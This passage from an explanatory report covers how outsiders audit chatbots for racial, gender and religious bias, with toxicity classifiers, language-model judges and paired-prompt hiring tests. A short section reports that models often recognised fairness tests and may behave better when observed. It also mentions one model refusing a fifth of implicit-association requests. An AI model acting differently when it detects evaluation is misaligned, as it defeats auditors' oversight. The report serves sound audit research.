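Kappa (κ), a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that the raters of SBIC, a collection of online posts, agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. If they called half the posts offensive, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and κ would be 0.52. If they called only a fifth offensive, chance would produce 68%, and κ would be 0.25. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of raters, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight groups in the study by Suvarna and colleagues.

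A rater's race or sex doesn't reliably predict their verdicts. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that African American raters were slightly more likely than a control group to mark comments as attacks on someone's identity, but the two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity overall. In one experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white and Black raters found tweets in African American English about equally offensive. In another, conservative raters found such posts more offensive than other raters did. People may be less likely to call a comment toxic if they agree with it, according to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023).

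An auditor who wants critics to trust a rate of racist or misogynistic answers based on human ratings should publish who the raters were and how often they disagreed. The raters for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) were 82% white, 4% Black and 63% liberal. With only three raters per answer, as in Google's tests of LaMDA, replacing one of them can reverse a close verdict.

### Toxicity classifiers

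Rating millions of answers by hand would be slow, expensive and distressing for the raters. A toxicity classifier can do it in seconds or hours. Its developers train it on comments that people have labelled, so that it can predict the labels of new ones. It gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a text counts as toxic.

The best-known classifier is Jigsaw's Perspective API, which has been free since 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues treated its score as the probability that a text is toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of comments in which half were toxic. In such a set, a score of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance that a text is toxic, but the same score corresponds to a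 chance of about 2% if only one text in a hundred is toxic.

Classifier scores often depend more on individual words than on meaning. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because the word "gay" appears in so many abusive comments. African American English causes similar errors. Ryu and colleagues cite research in which classifiers flagged it as offensive up to twice as often as other English. If a chatbot answers in the user's own dialect, a classifier could make it look more abusive towards Black users even when its answers are equally friendly to everyone.

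Automated moderation services can miss racist text and flag text that objects to racism. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. All five tended to miss implicit hate, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race. They also tended to flag counter-speech, which challenges hate and often repeats its words. A chatbot could therefore get a worse score for explaining why a slur is racist than for politely asserting that dark-skinned people are worth less.

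Even a better classifier would be unreliable if it scored only the chatbot's reply. If a user asks whether Muslims are more violent than Christians and the chatbot answers "Yes, they are," the reply looks harmless without the question. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of an answer, or roughly 80 words, according to the 2026 review. It would have missed a racist remark in the last paragraph of an essay.

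A classifier's rating can also depend on the language of the answer. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that a moderation policy based on the toxicity classifier Perspective would catch four times as many tweets in German as it would if the same tweets were translated into English. If an auditor used Perspective to compare a chatbot's German and English answers, the difference in scores might mostly reflect the classifier's bias.

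Suvarna and colleagues also compared automatic verdicts with those of raters from the group each text was about. Perspective agreed with the raters 58.6% of the time and OpenAI's moderation service 63.6%. These are poor results, since about 40% of the texts in the whole collection counted as toxic, and a program that called every text harmless would agree with the raters about 60% of the time. But the texts were harder to classify than most of what chatbots write.

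### A thousand answers, ten of them hateful

A classifier can be far more accurate than this and still produce a misleading rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are truly hateful, and the classifier catches 90% of the hateful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags

0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 990 = 9 + 19.8 ≈ 29 answers.

Only 9 of the 29 flagged answers are hateful. Counting every flagged answer as hateful would give a rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

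If the company then retrains the chatbot and eliminates nine of the ten hateful answers, the classifier will still flag about 21 answers, down from 29. A 90% reduction in hateful answers will therefore look like a reduction of just over a quarter. False alarms can also make a disparity appear where none exists. If the classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers in African American English, it will flag about 49 in 1,000 of them, compared with 29 in 1,000 for other answers, even if each set contains ten hateful answers.

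An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In this example, the correction gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, which is the true rate. But a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate were really 2.5%, the same 29 flags would imply a true rate of only about 0.4%. The auditor therefore has to measure the error rates on answers like those in the test, because error rates measured on newspaper comments may be badly wrong for a chatbot.

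### How Perspective made newer models look safer

RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, made Perspective a standard scorer for language models. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each in half. A model continued each first half 25 times, and Perspective scored every continuation. Gehman and colleagues reported the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

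GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the others. If all the non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, the 50% figure would mean that fewer than 3% of individual continuations of those prompts were toxic. As a check, the researchers judged 100 texts by GPT-2, an earlier model, and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. They also acknowledged that Perspective was biased against minorities.

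Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without telling its users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore prompts it had scored before (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way.

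Many of the changes were improvements. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, had scored 0.87 in 2020 and now scored 0.01, while scores for some sentences full of inventive swearing had risen sharply. But even when a classifier improves, its new scores cannot be compared with its old ones. Pozzobon (2023), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that GPT-3's average highest score on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when researchers rescored the same continuations. A new model that scored 0.62 in 2023 would have looked much safer than GPT-3 with its published 0.75, even though both would have scored the same on the updated classifier.

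The changes also affected HELM, a public ranking of language models that started in November 2022. Its organisers added models at different times and kept the old scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking, which lists the least toxic model first. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had similar scores.

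Pozzobon and her colleagues worked at the AI company Cohere and its research lab, and Cohere's models kept their places near the top of the ranking. This is a reason to check their work, and outsiders could do so at the time because HELM had published the outputs. The researchers recommend that a ranking's organisers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore them whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the organisers should rescore every model. The models may have changed too, but if their outputs are saved, everyone can at least score them with the same version of the classifier.

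Using Perspective for both filtering and grading could also hide its mistakes. According to the 2026 review, Google and DeepMind used it to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly removed harmless text in African American English, a model would learn and produce less of that dialect. The model could then get a better toxicity score partly because of Perspective's error.

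Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs or check a published rate. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers compare future classifiers with it, but the archive can't provide scores for texts that nobody submitted.

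The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, which anyone can download, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name that always points to the latest version, so the scores can change without warning.

### Language models as judges

Auditors increasingly use a language model to score answers. They send it the answer, a definition of hate or bias and a list of permitted verdicts, and it returns one of those verdicts. Unlike Perspective, it can also read the user's question and apply whatever definition the auditor chooses. However, the scoring model may have prejudices of its own, since it is also a language model.

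*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on text that other models had written and people had already labelled. Its labels matched the human ones 86.4% of the time, which is about as good as the best classifiers in the original study. Most of its errors were on harmless texts. It called 748 of them hateful, or about 18%, and called 270 hateful texts harmless. At the same error rates, it would flag about 186 of the 1,000 answers in the example above, still only 9 of them hateful. It would do much better on ordinary conversations, because half the prompts in the study asked for something negative about a group, and many came with instructions designed to defeat the models' safeguards.

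The judge's errors also varied with the group the text was about. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for text about Christians but only about 0.75 for text about Asian people and 0.76 for text about Black people, on a measure that combines the share of hateful texts it found with the share of its flags that were right. An auditor who used it to compare how a chatbot talks about Christians and Black people could mistake the judge's errors for the chatbot's prejudice.

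A judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Becker and colleagues had nine models write new text and compared the judge's labels with people's on 100 samples from each. The labels differed on 36% of the samples from OPT, an older model from Meta, mostly because the judge labeled harmless text hateful. The judge made no mistakes on the samples from GPT-5-nano, which usually refused to answer. OPT did produce far more hate, but the judge exaggerated the gap. Refusals are easy to score, so a judge that does well on them may still do badly on a newer model that answers. *HateBench* (2025), the original study, found that classifiers performed poorly on hate speech from newer models.

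Small changes in spelling, wording or punctuation can change a judge's verdict. Ryu and colleagues added typos and slang to 3,822 answers that four judges had already scored, and removed punctuation. At realistic levels of these changes, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from 2024, changed up to 12%. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as the reverse. Chatbots seldom misspell words, so this matters most when a judge also reads what users type. Signs of the speaker's ethnicity can also affect verdicts. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four language models sometimes reversed their verdicts on whether a text was hateful when researchers added such signs.

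The verdict also depends on the choice of judge and its instructions. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which different language models often gave markedly different verdicts on the same text. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), researchers told models to adopt various personality types, and the verdicts changed considerably. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked judges whether a classifier had relied on a stereotype. When the researchers asked directly, the small model Qwen3-4B answered yes in 86 of 4,000 cases. When they asked it to pick out the words behind the decision and checked those for references to a group, the count rose to 2,063.

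*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with two human raters about stereotypes almost as well as the raters agreed with each other. But this check covered only 150 answers, and the raters were two of the paper's authors, who presumably understood its definitions better than most people would. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) points out that a judge can rank systems well while making many mistakes on individual answers. An auditor might then trust the judge's ranking of two chatbots but not its figure for how often either one gives racist answers.

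An auditor should therefore publish the version and instructions of the judge, preferably an open-weight one, and have people check some of its verdicts. This is hard when hateful answers are rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 are hateful, a random sample of 100 will contain about one, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The auditor can add a few hundred answers that people have already labelled hateful, provided they resemble what the chatbot would write. Almost any judge would do well on a set made up of slurs, even one that failed to flag the sentence about Maria.

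## How can outsiders test for unequal treatment?

An auditor can find out whether a chatbot treats women and men differently without first deciding which of its answers are sexist. The strongest tool for someone with only black-box access is the paired-prompt test, in which the auditor sends prompts that differ only in a sign of the person's group. If the answers differ consistently, that sign must be the cause. The August searches about being alone with an Algerian or an Italian were a rough version of this test, with few repetitions.

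### From CVs to prompts

Social scientists have tested people in this way for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues. In the best-known experiment, in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. The White names drew 50% more callbacks (rates of roughly 9.7% against 6.5%), according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). A 2022 study that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Researchers still use the method on human employers, as in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), which covers 9,220 job openings.

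A recruiter who received the same CV twice under different names would become suspicious, so researchers usually have to vary the CVs and rely on averages over many employers. A language model normally has no access to earlier API requests, so an auditor can send it two applications that are identical except for the name.

### How to run the test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot writes weaker references for women engineers than for men. She first fixes the prompt, the model identifier and the outcome she will count, such as whether the reference mentions technical skill. If she chose the outcome after reading the answers, she could almost always find some word that appeared more often for one sex. She then writes two versions of the prompt that differ only in the name and matching pronouns. Since answers vary, she sends each version many times, in a new conversation each time.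 She also mixes up the order, so that a change to the model halfway through the test affects both versions equally.

The basic result is a difference between two averages:

gap = average outcome for men's names − average outcome for women's names.

Suppose she uses four names of each sex and collects 500 references for each name, 4,000 in all. These are the shares of references that mention technical skill:

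| Men's names | Share | Women's names | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 62% | Maria | 48% |
| David | 55% | Susan | 57% |
| Kevin | 49% | Linda | 46% |
| Peter | 58% | Karen | 53% |
| **Average** | **56%** | **Average** | **51%** |

The gap is 5 percentage points. If the 4,000 references were independent tests, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points, and the gap would look real. But the shares vary a lot within each sex. Mark and Kevin are 13 points apart, and Susan does better than David. With only four names of each sex, the auditor may have picked men's names that happen to do well.

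She should therefore treat each name as one observation. If s is the standard deviation of the shares within a group and k is the number of names in it,

standard error of the gap = √(s²/k for the men + s²/k for the women)
= √(30/4 + 24.7/4) ≈ 3.7 points.

With so few names, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 times the standard error, or 9 points, so the true gap could be from 4 points in favour of women to 14 points in favour of men. Collecting more references for the same eight names would hardly reduce this margin, but using forty names of each sex with the same spread would cut it to just over 2 points. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, a thirteen-month audit of simulated venture-funding decisions, Facchini (2026) made 5,400 calls in each run but based the statistics on the 36 names used.

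The auditor can ignore the variation between names only if her claim is about those particular names. Thousands of references for Mark and Maria could show that the chatbot treats Mark better than Maria, but not that it treats men better than women. The chatbot might be reacting to Maria as a Hispanic name.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Gaebler and colleagues ran one of the more realistic paired-prompt tests. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They removed names, pronouns, colleges and other signs of identity, then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They gave each version one of 20 names that strongly signalled its group. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each read the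 CVs and interview transcripts for all 6,408 versions, summarised each applicant's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This check matters because a model that didn't recognize an applicant's race or sex would show no gap in treatment even if it was prejudiced.

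The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps. In tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not just matching teachers to the local pupils.

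The same applications show why pairing is useful. When Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to receive a 5, but less likely to receive at least a 4. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have separated bias from differences in qualifications.

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models a simpler task. For each of 6,006 entry-level job advertisements, they built four pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. The model had to say yes or no to a phone interview. Pairs that receive the same answer cancel out, so

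gap = (pairs in which only the White applicant gets a yes − pairs in which only the Black applicant does) / all pairs.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, this gives (953 − 443) / 24,024, or about 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

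To calculate their margins of error, Gaebler and colleagues grouped their results by real application, and Gao and colleagues grouped theirs by job advertisement. This accounts for the repeated use of each application or advertisement. Neither team grouped results by name, so the published margins don't account for the possibility that a few names on the lists were unusual, and they may be somewhat too narrow.

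The two audits also disagreed about GPT-3.5. One found that it rated women and minorities higher, and the other found that it favoured men and White applicants. Both could be right, because the first had the model give considered ratings of real teachers, while the second had it make one-word decisions about invented applicants for office jobs. They may also have tested different versions of the model. A claim that a model is biased against Black applicants should specify the task.

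Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether question format could explain such disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tried both formats, and a yes-or-no question, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 queries to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant racial gap after correction for multiple comparisons.

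A null result is informative only if the test could have found a gap, so the researchers planted artificial disparities in some of the data to check. They reliably detected the large ones but not the small ones. In rankings of job applicants, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but the results for borrowers and patients were too imprecise for them to do so. The audit is good evidence that these models have no large racial gaps on these tasks, but it can't rule out small ones.

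The audit also uncovered errors that could easily be mistaken for prejudice. Models favoured the candidate listed first, by about as much as the largest racial effect in the same test. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would have mistaken this for a preference for White people. In another part of the audit, the Black and White names had been on applications of different quality, which produced an apparent racial effect of 0.32 rating points. The effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the names on the same applications.

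### When the output is a page of text

Many people use language models to write, and written text is harder to compare than a rating or a yes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) studied summaries of care records. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, took notes about 617 older people from a London local authority and used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the person's sex changed. He excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because the swap would have changed more than the sex. He also checked that the two versions matched in number of sentences and words per sentence.

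Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes, while Gemma, a Google model from 2024, showed the most. Gemma used "unable" 373 times in summaries about men and 276 times in summaries about women. It used "complex", usually of a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same notes had "subsequent health complications".

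The average difference was smaller than in these examples. Across all of Gemma's summaries, words about physical health were about 5% more common for men, and words about mental health were about 8% more common. Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in the output of all four models, so the gap came mainly from omissions, though a single omission could still matter to the woman concerned.

It is less obvious which sex the gap favours. Programs that score the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but councils allocate care according to need, so a blunt account of a man's problems could get him more help. An auditor who used only the tone scores might have concluded that Gemma was biased against men. Rickman didn't test how social workers respond to the summaries, so the harm to women is plausible but unproven. He also discarded a third scoring program because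 it gave different scores to the original notes when only the person's sex changed.

Gemma and the other three models are open-weight, so anyone can rerun the test. The real notes are private, but Rickman published his code and about 400 artificial notes, and he found much the same pattern in those. The result is weak evidence about Gemini, Google's closed model, but an outsider could send Gemini the same artificial notes through its API.

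### Everyday decisions and hidden associations

Most audits of this kind concern hiring or another formal decision. People now also use language models as agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping and booking appointments. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for disparities in choices of this sort. A language model invented 20 characters for each group, with names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then played each character in the same situation, such as deciding whether to fill in the census online. The researchers defined the gap as

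gap = highest share choosing an option in any group − lowest share in any group.

One study collected 506 cases covering race, gender identity and political views. For example, only a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in other political groups did. Across 20 situations, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made such assumptions about a real user might leave that person with fewer records to support a complaint or refund request.

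This measure produces large gaps by chance. If six groups of 20 characters all chose between two options at random, the average gap would be about 28 percentage points. Alexander and colleagues therefore kept only gaps that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. But when a situation failed this test, their program could replace it up to three times. Four attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Among the 804 combinations of activity and group that they tried, that could mean as many as 150 false cases.

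Most of the cases are probably not flukes, however. The researchers reran 306 of them on models from Google and Alibaba, and each model put the groups in the same order more than 90% of the time. A more serious problem is that the characters differed in other ways besides their group. Non-binary characters often chose the more private option, but if the model had invented them as shy, their shyness could explain the choice. And because the researchers searched for disparities, their atlas shows where agents may stereotype people but not how often they do.

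The researchers also asked 500 Americans to choose which of two cases more urgently needed review. Across 8,010 choices, participants who saw the same pair picked the same case only 52.9% of the time. Some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. For example, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door, and one participant thought that this "definitely fits". Public votes could help auditors decide where to look next, but they could also leave the most familiar stereotypes unexamined.

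Stereotypes may also affect how a model reaches an answer. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), a study from Rutgers and Washington University in St. Louis, adapted the Implicit Association Test. In this psychological test, people usually sort words more slowly when the instructions go against a common association. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the researchers counted the tokens in those steps instead of measuring time.

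In one study, researchers told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", then reversed the instruction. They ran ten such tests, with 12,920 API calls to each closed model. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association, and three other models showed a similar pattern in most of the tests. On race and gender, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly used more tokens when the instruction matched the association. It also refused 21% of the requests and often named the psychological test behind the task in its reasoning. OpenAI did not reveal o3-mini's reasoning, but its API reported the length, which was enough for this test.

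The models also used more tokens to sort insects as pleasant and flowers as unpleasant, so the test seems to measure how familiar an association is. That is different from how a model treats people. For example, a model that uses more tokens to put Steve under "family" may still write equally good references for Steve and Amy.

Researchers disagree about whether such associations predict decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that they did in medical tasks across ten models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title. Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning helps. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it weakened the associations in some models, while Jia and colleagues saw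 no significant reduction. For now, a stereotyped association is a good reason to run a paired-prompt test on real decisions, but it can't replace that test.

### Getting by with fewer queries

A large audit can be expensive, especially if the auditor has to repeat it after every update to the model. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method called BAFA, short for Bounded Active Fairness Auditor, that chooses the most informative queries. It doesn't compare paired prompts. It measures whether a model is more accurate for one group than for another, as a hate speech detector might be if it often failed to recognise abuse of Muslims. Accuracy here means the chance that the model scores a random hateful comment higher than a random harmless one:

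gap = accuracy for group A − accuracy for group B.

BAFA starts with a small sample of comments and the model's scores for them. It then trains two small stand-in models that must roughly reproduce those scores. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible, so the true gap should lie between those two values. Next, BAFA queries the real model on the comments that the stand-ins score most differently, because those answers should narrow the range fastest. It repeats the training and querying until the range is narrow enough.

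In a test on a detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, BAFA needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling, balanced across groups, needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini classified people's occupations from their biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling 1,748. The difference was much smaller for rougher estimates. To get within 0.05 on the biographies, BAFA needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling 212.

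These figures may be optimistic for a real audit. The researchers knew the true gap, so they could see when the average error fell below their target. An outsider would have to use the range between the two stand-ins to decide when to stop, and might need more queries. BAFA also requires a numerical score from the model and a set of correctly labeled texts, so it could help someone audit a moderation service, but not the references that a chatbot writes for Maria and Mark.

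### How a test can mislead

A name can signal more than race or sex. Mildred sounds older than Madison, and a model trained on American writing may associate a distinctively Black name with a poorer background. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they can't separate race from class in the names they used. If a model rejects people because their names suggest poverty, those people still have a legitimate complaint, but "the model is racist" may be the wrong explanation. Auditors can reduce the problem by matching names for age and class. They could also state each person's race, but models may be less likely to show bias when race is explicit.

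A company could pass a name test by deleting names before the model reads an application. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately from the rest of the application. Removing names and pronouns also barely changed the gaps between groups of real applicants. A hiring program could therefore give Maria and Mark the same score when only their names differ, yet still mark down applicants who mention a women's college or a Black student society.

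Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked them what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models volunteered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They had also ranked the four applicants equally every time, but this doesn't prove they were hiding a preference, since they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. This simple test could not have revealed a preference even if the models had one. When the researchers spread the names across applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. This disguised version is the better way for an auditor to learn how a model treats real applicants.

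The choice of outcome can also make a model look fairer than it is. Facchini cites research in which OpenAI's models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but were no more likely to rank them first. A test that counted only last places would have found an improvement, even though the founders would have been no closer to getting funding.

Auditors also need to look for gaps in both directions. Most of the newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favored women and minorities, the opposite of what critics usually expect. This is good evidence against the accusation that those models reject Black applicants because of their names. It does not show that the models are fair, since a White applicant who loses an interview because of his name has also been treated unequally.

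Finally, a paired-prompt test provides almost no evidence about unprompted abuse. In the study by Gao and colleagues, for example, the models could answer only yes or no, so they could not have insulted anyone. Collecting full answers would help only if the abuse was fairly common. If a chatbot added a slur to one in 10,000 references for Black applicants and to none for White ones, an audit with 24,024 references for each group would probably find two or three slurs, too few to show a statistically significant difference.

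## Why do audit results go out of date?

A careful paired-prompt test shows how a model behaved on the days of the test. If the company later changes the model, the result may no longer describe the answers users receive, and outsiders usually can't go back to check. Google corrected AI Overviews in August 2026 after bad publicity, so people knew to look for a change, but most changes attract far less attention.

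### What can change behind a model's name

A program requests a model by its identifier, for example gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The company can change the model's answers without changing the identifier or the weights, by altering a safety filter, a default setting, or the hardware and software that run the model. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it relaunched its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights. The example comes from Facchini, who examined the documentation and contracts of six AI providers as part of the venture-funding study. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output.

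A company can also switch the model that a name refers to. Providers often offer an undated name, such as "gpt-4", and redirect it to newer versions. Names with a version number are safer, but they can be redirected too. Since 8 October 2026, Google has used gemini-3.8-flash to answer requests for gemini-3.7-flash. It disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the answers, so an auditor who missed the changelog could have tested the wrong model without knowing.

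Companies eventually retire their models. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for its main models, unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Facchini found no reason for the shorter notice, and no contract from any of the six providers that guaranteed a stable model. Three months may be too short for other researchers to read a published audit, find funding and repeat it. It is also much shorter than the year for which some laws let a company rely on an audit.

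A retired model may still exist. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company lasts, and OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. In both cases, an outsider would need the company's cooperation to repeat a test whose results embarrassed the company.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

Even a model that nobody has touched may not repeat itself, because the software chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

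probability of a token is proportional to e^(score / temperature).

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability, and at 0 the software always picks that token. Auditors who want repeatable results often choose 0, although some models don't allow it. Facchini could not set a temperature for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

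Identical requests often produce different answers even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to prevent this. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A large model does billions of such additions for each token, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so one reference for Maria may praise her technical skill and the next her reliability.

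Auditors therefore need to know how much a model's answers to the same questions vary before they can say that the model has changed. The easiest way to measure this variation is to run the whole test twice in the same week.

### A finding about GPT-3 that nobody can repeat

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reported one of the best-known results about religious bias. GPT-3 continued the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained a violent word or phrase, compared with about 15% for Christians. When asked to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", GPT-3 answered "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. For "Jewish", the most stereotyped answer was "money", which came up 5% of the time.

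The 66% figure is less exact than it looks. The researchers collected about two dozen terms by reading GPT-3's output, and counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of them in whole or in part. One term was "shot". In a related experiment, GPT-3 wrote a story about two Muslims who order shots of vodka, which this search would count as violent. But the same errors could occur for every religion, so they can't explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

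The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. Abid and colleagues added a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working," before the opening words. The six most effective adjectives reduced the share of violent completions to 20%, though "calm" made little difference.

The paper gives the exact prompt, settings and word list, which is more than many audits do, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test. The test used davinci, a version of GPT-3. OpenAI never published the model's weights and, according to its *Deprecations*, shut the model down on 4 January 2024. Someone who reran the original program after that date might not have noticed the change. OpenAI had announced in July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that requests for "davinci" would automatically go to a newer model, davinci-002. It later scheduled that model's shutdown too, for 28 September 2026.

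Other researchers tested GPT-3's successors while those models were still available. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) used similar prompts on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained on human ratings to reduce offensive output. InstructGPT wrote few violent stories and showed only a weak bias against Muslims. But when the researchers replaced the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names, the share of violent stories rose several-fold. An earlier paper on the same series of models, *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), also concluded that the retraining had not removed the association.

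ChatGPT, which came later, was much more biased than InstructGPT when the prompt mentioned Muslims explicitly, though less than GPT-3 had been. Part of the difference from GPT-3 comes from a stricter definition of violence, since Hemmatian and colleagues had people check the stories their word list flagged. A critic who quoted the 66% figure against ChatGPT in 2023 would have exaggerated its bias, and a company that cited InstructGPT's good results in its defence would have been just as misleading. OpenAI shut down the InstructGPT models on the same day as davinci, so nobody can repeat the test that showed the improvement either.

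### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

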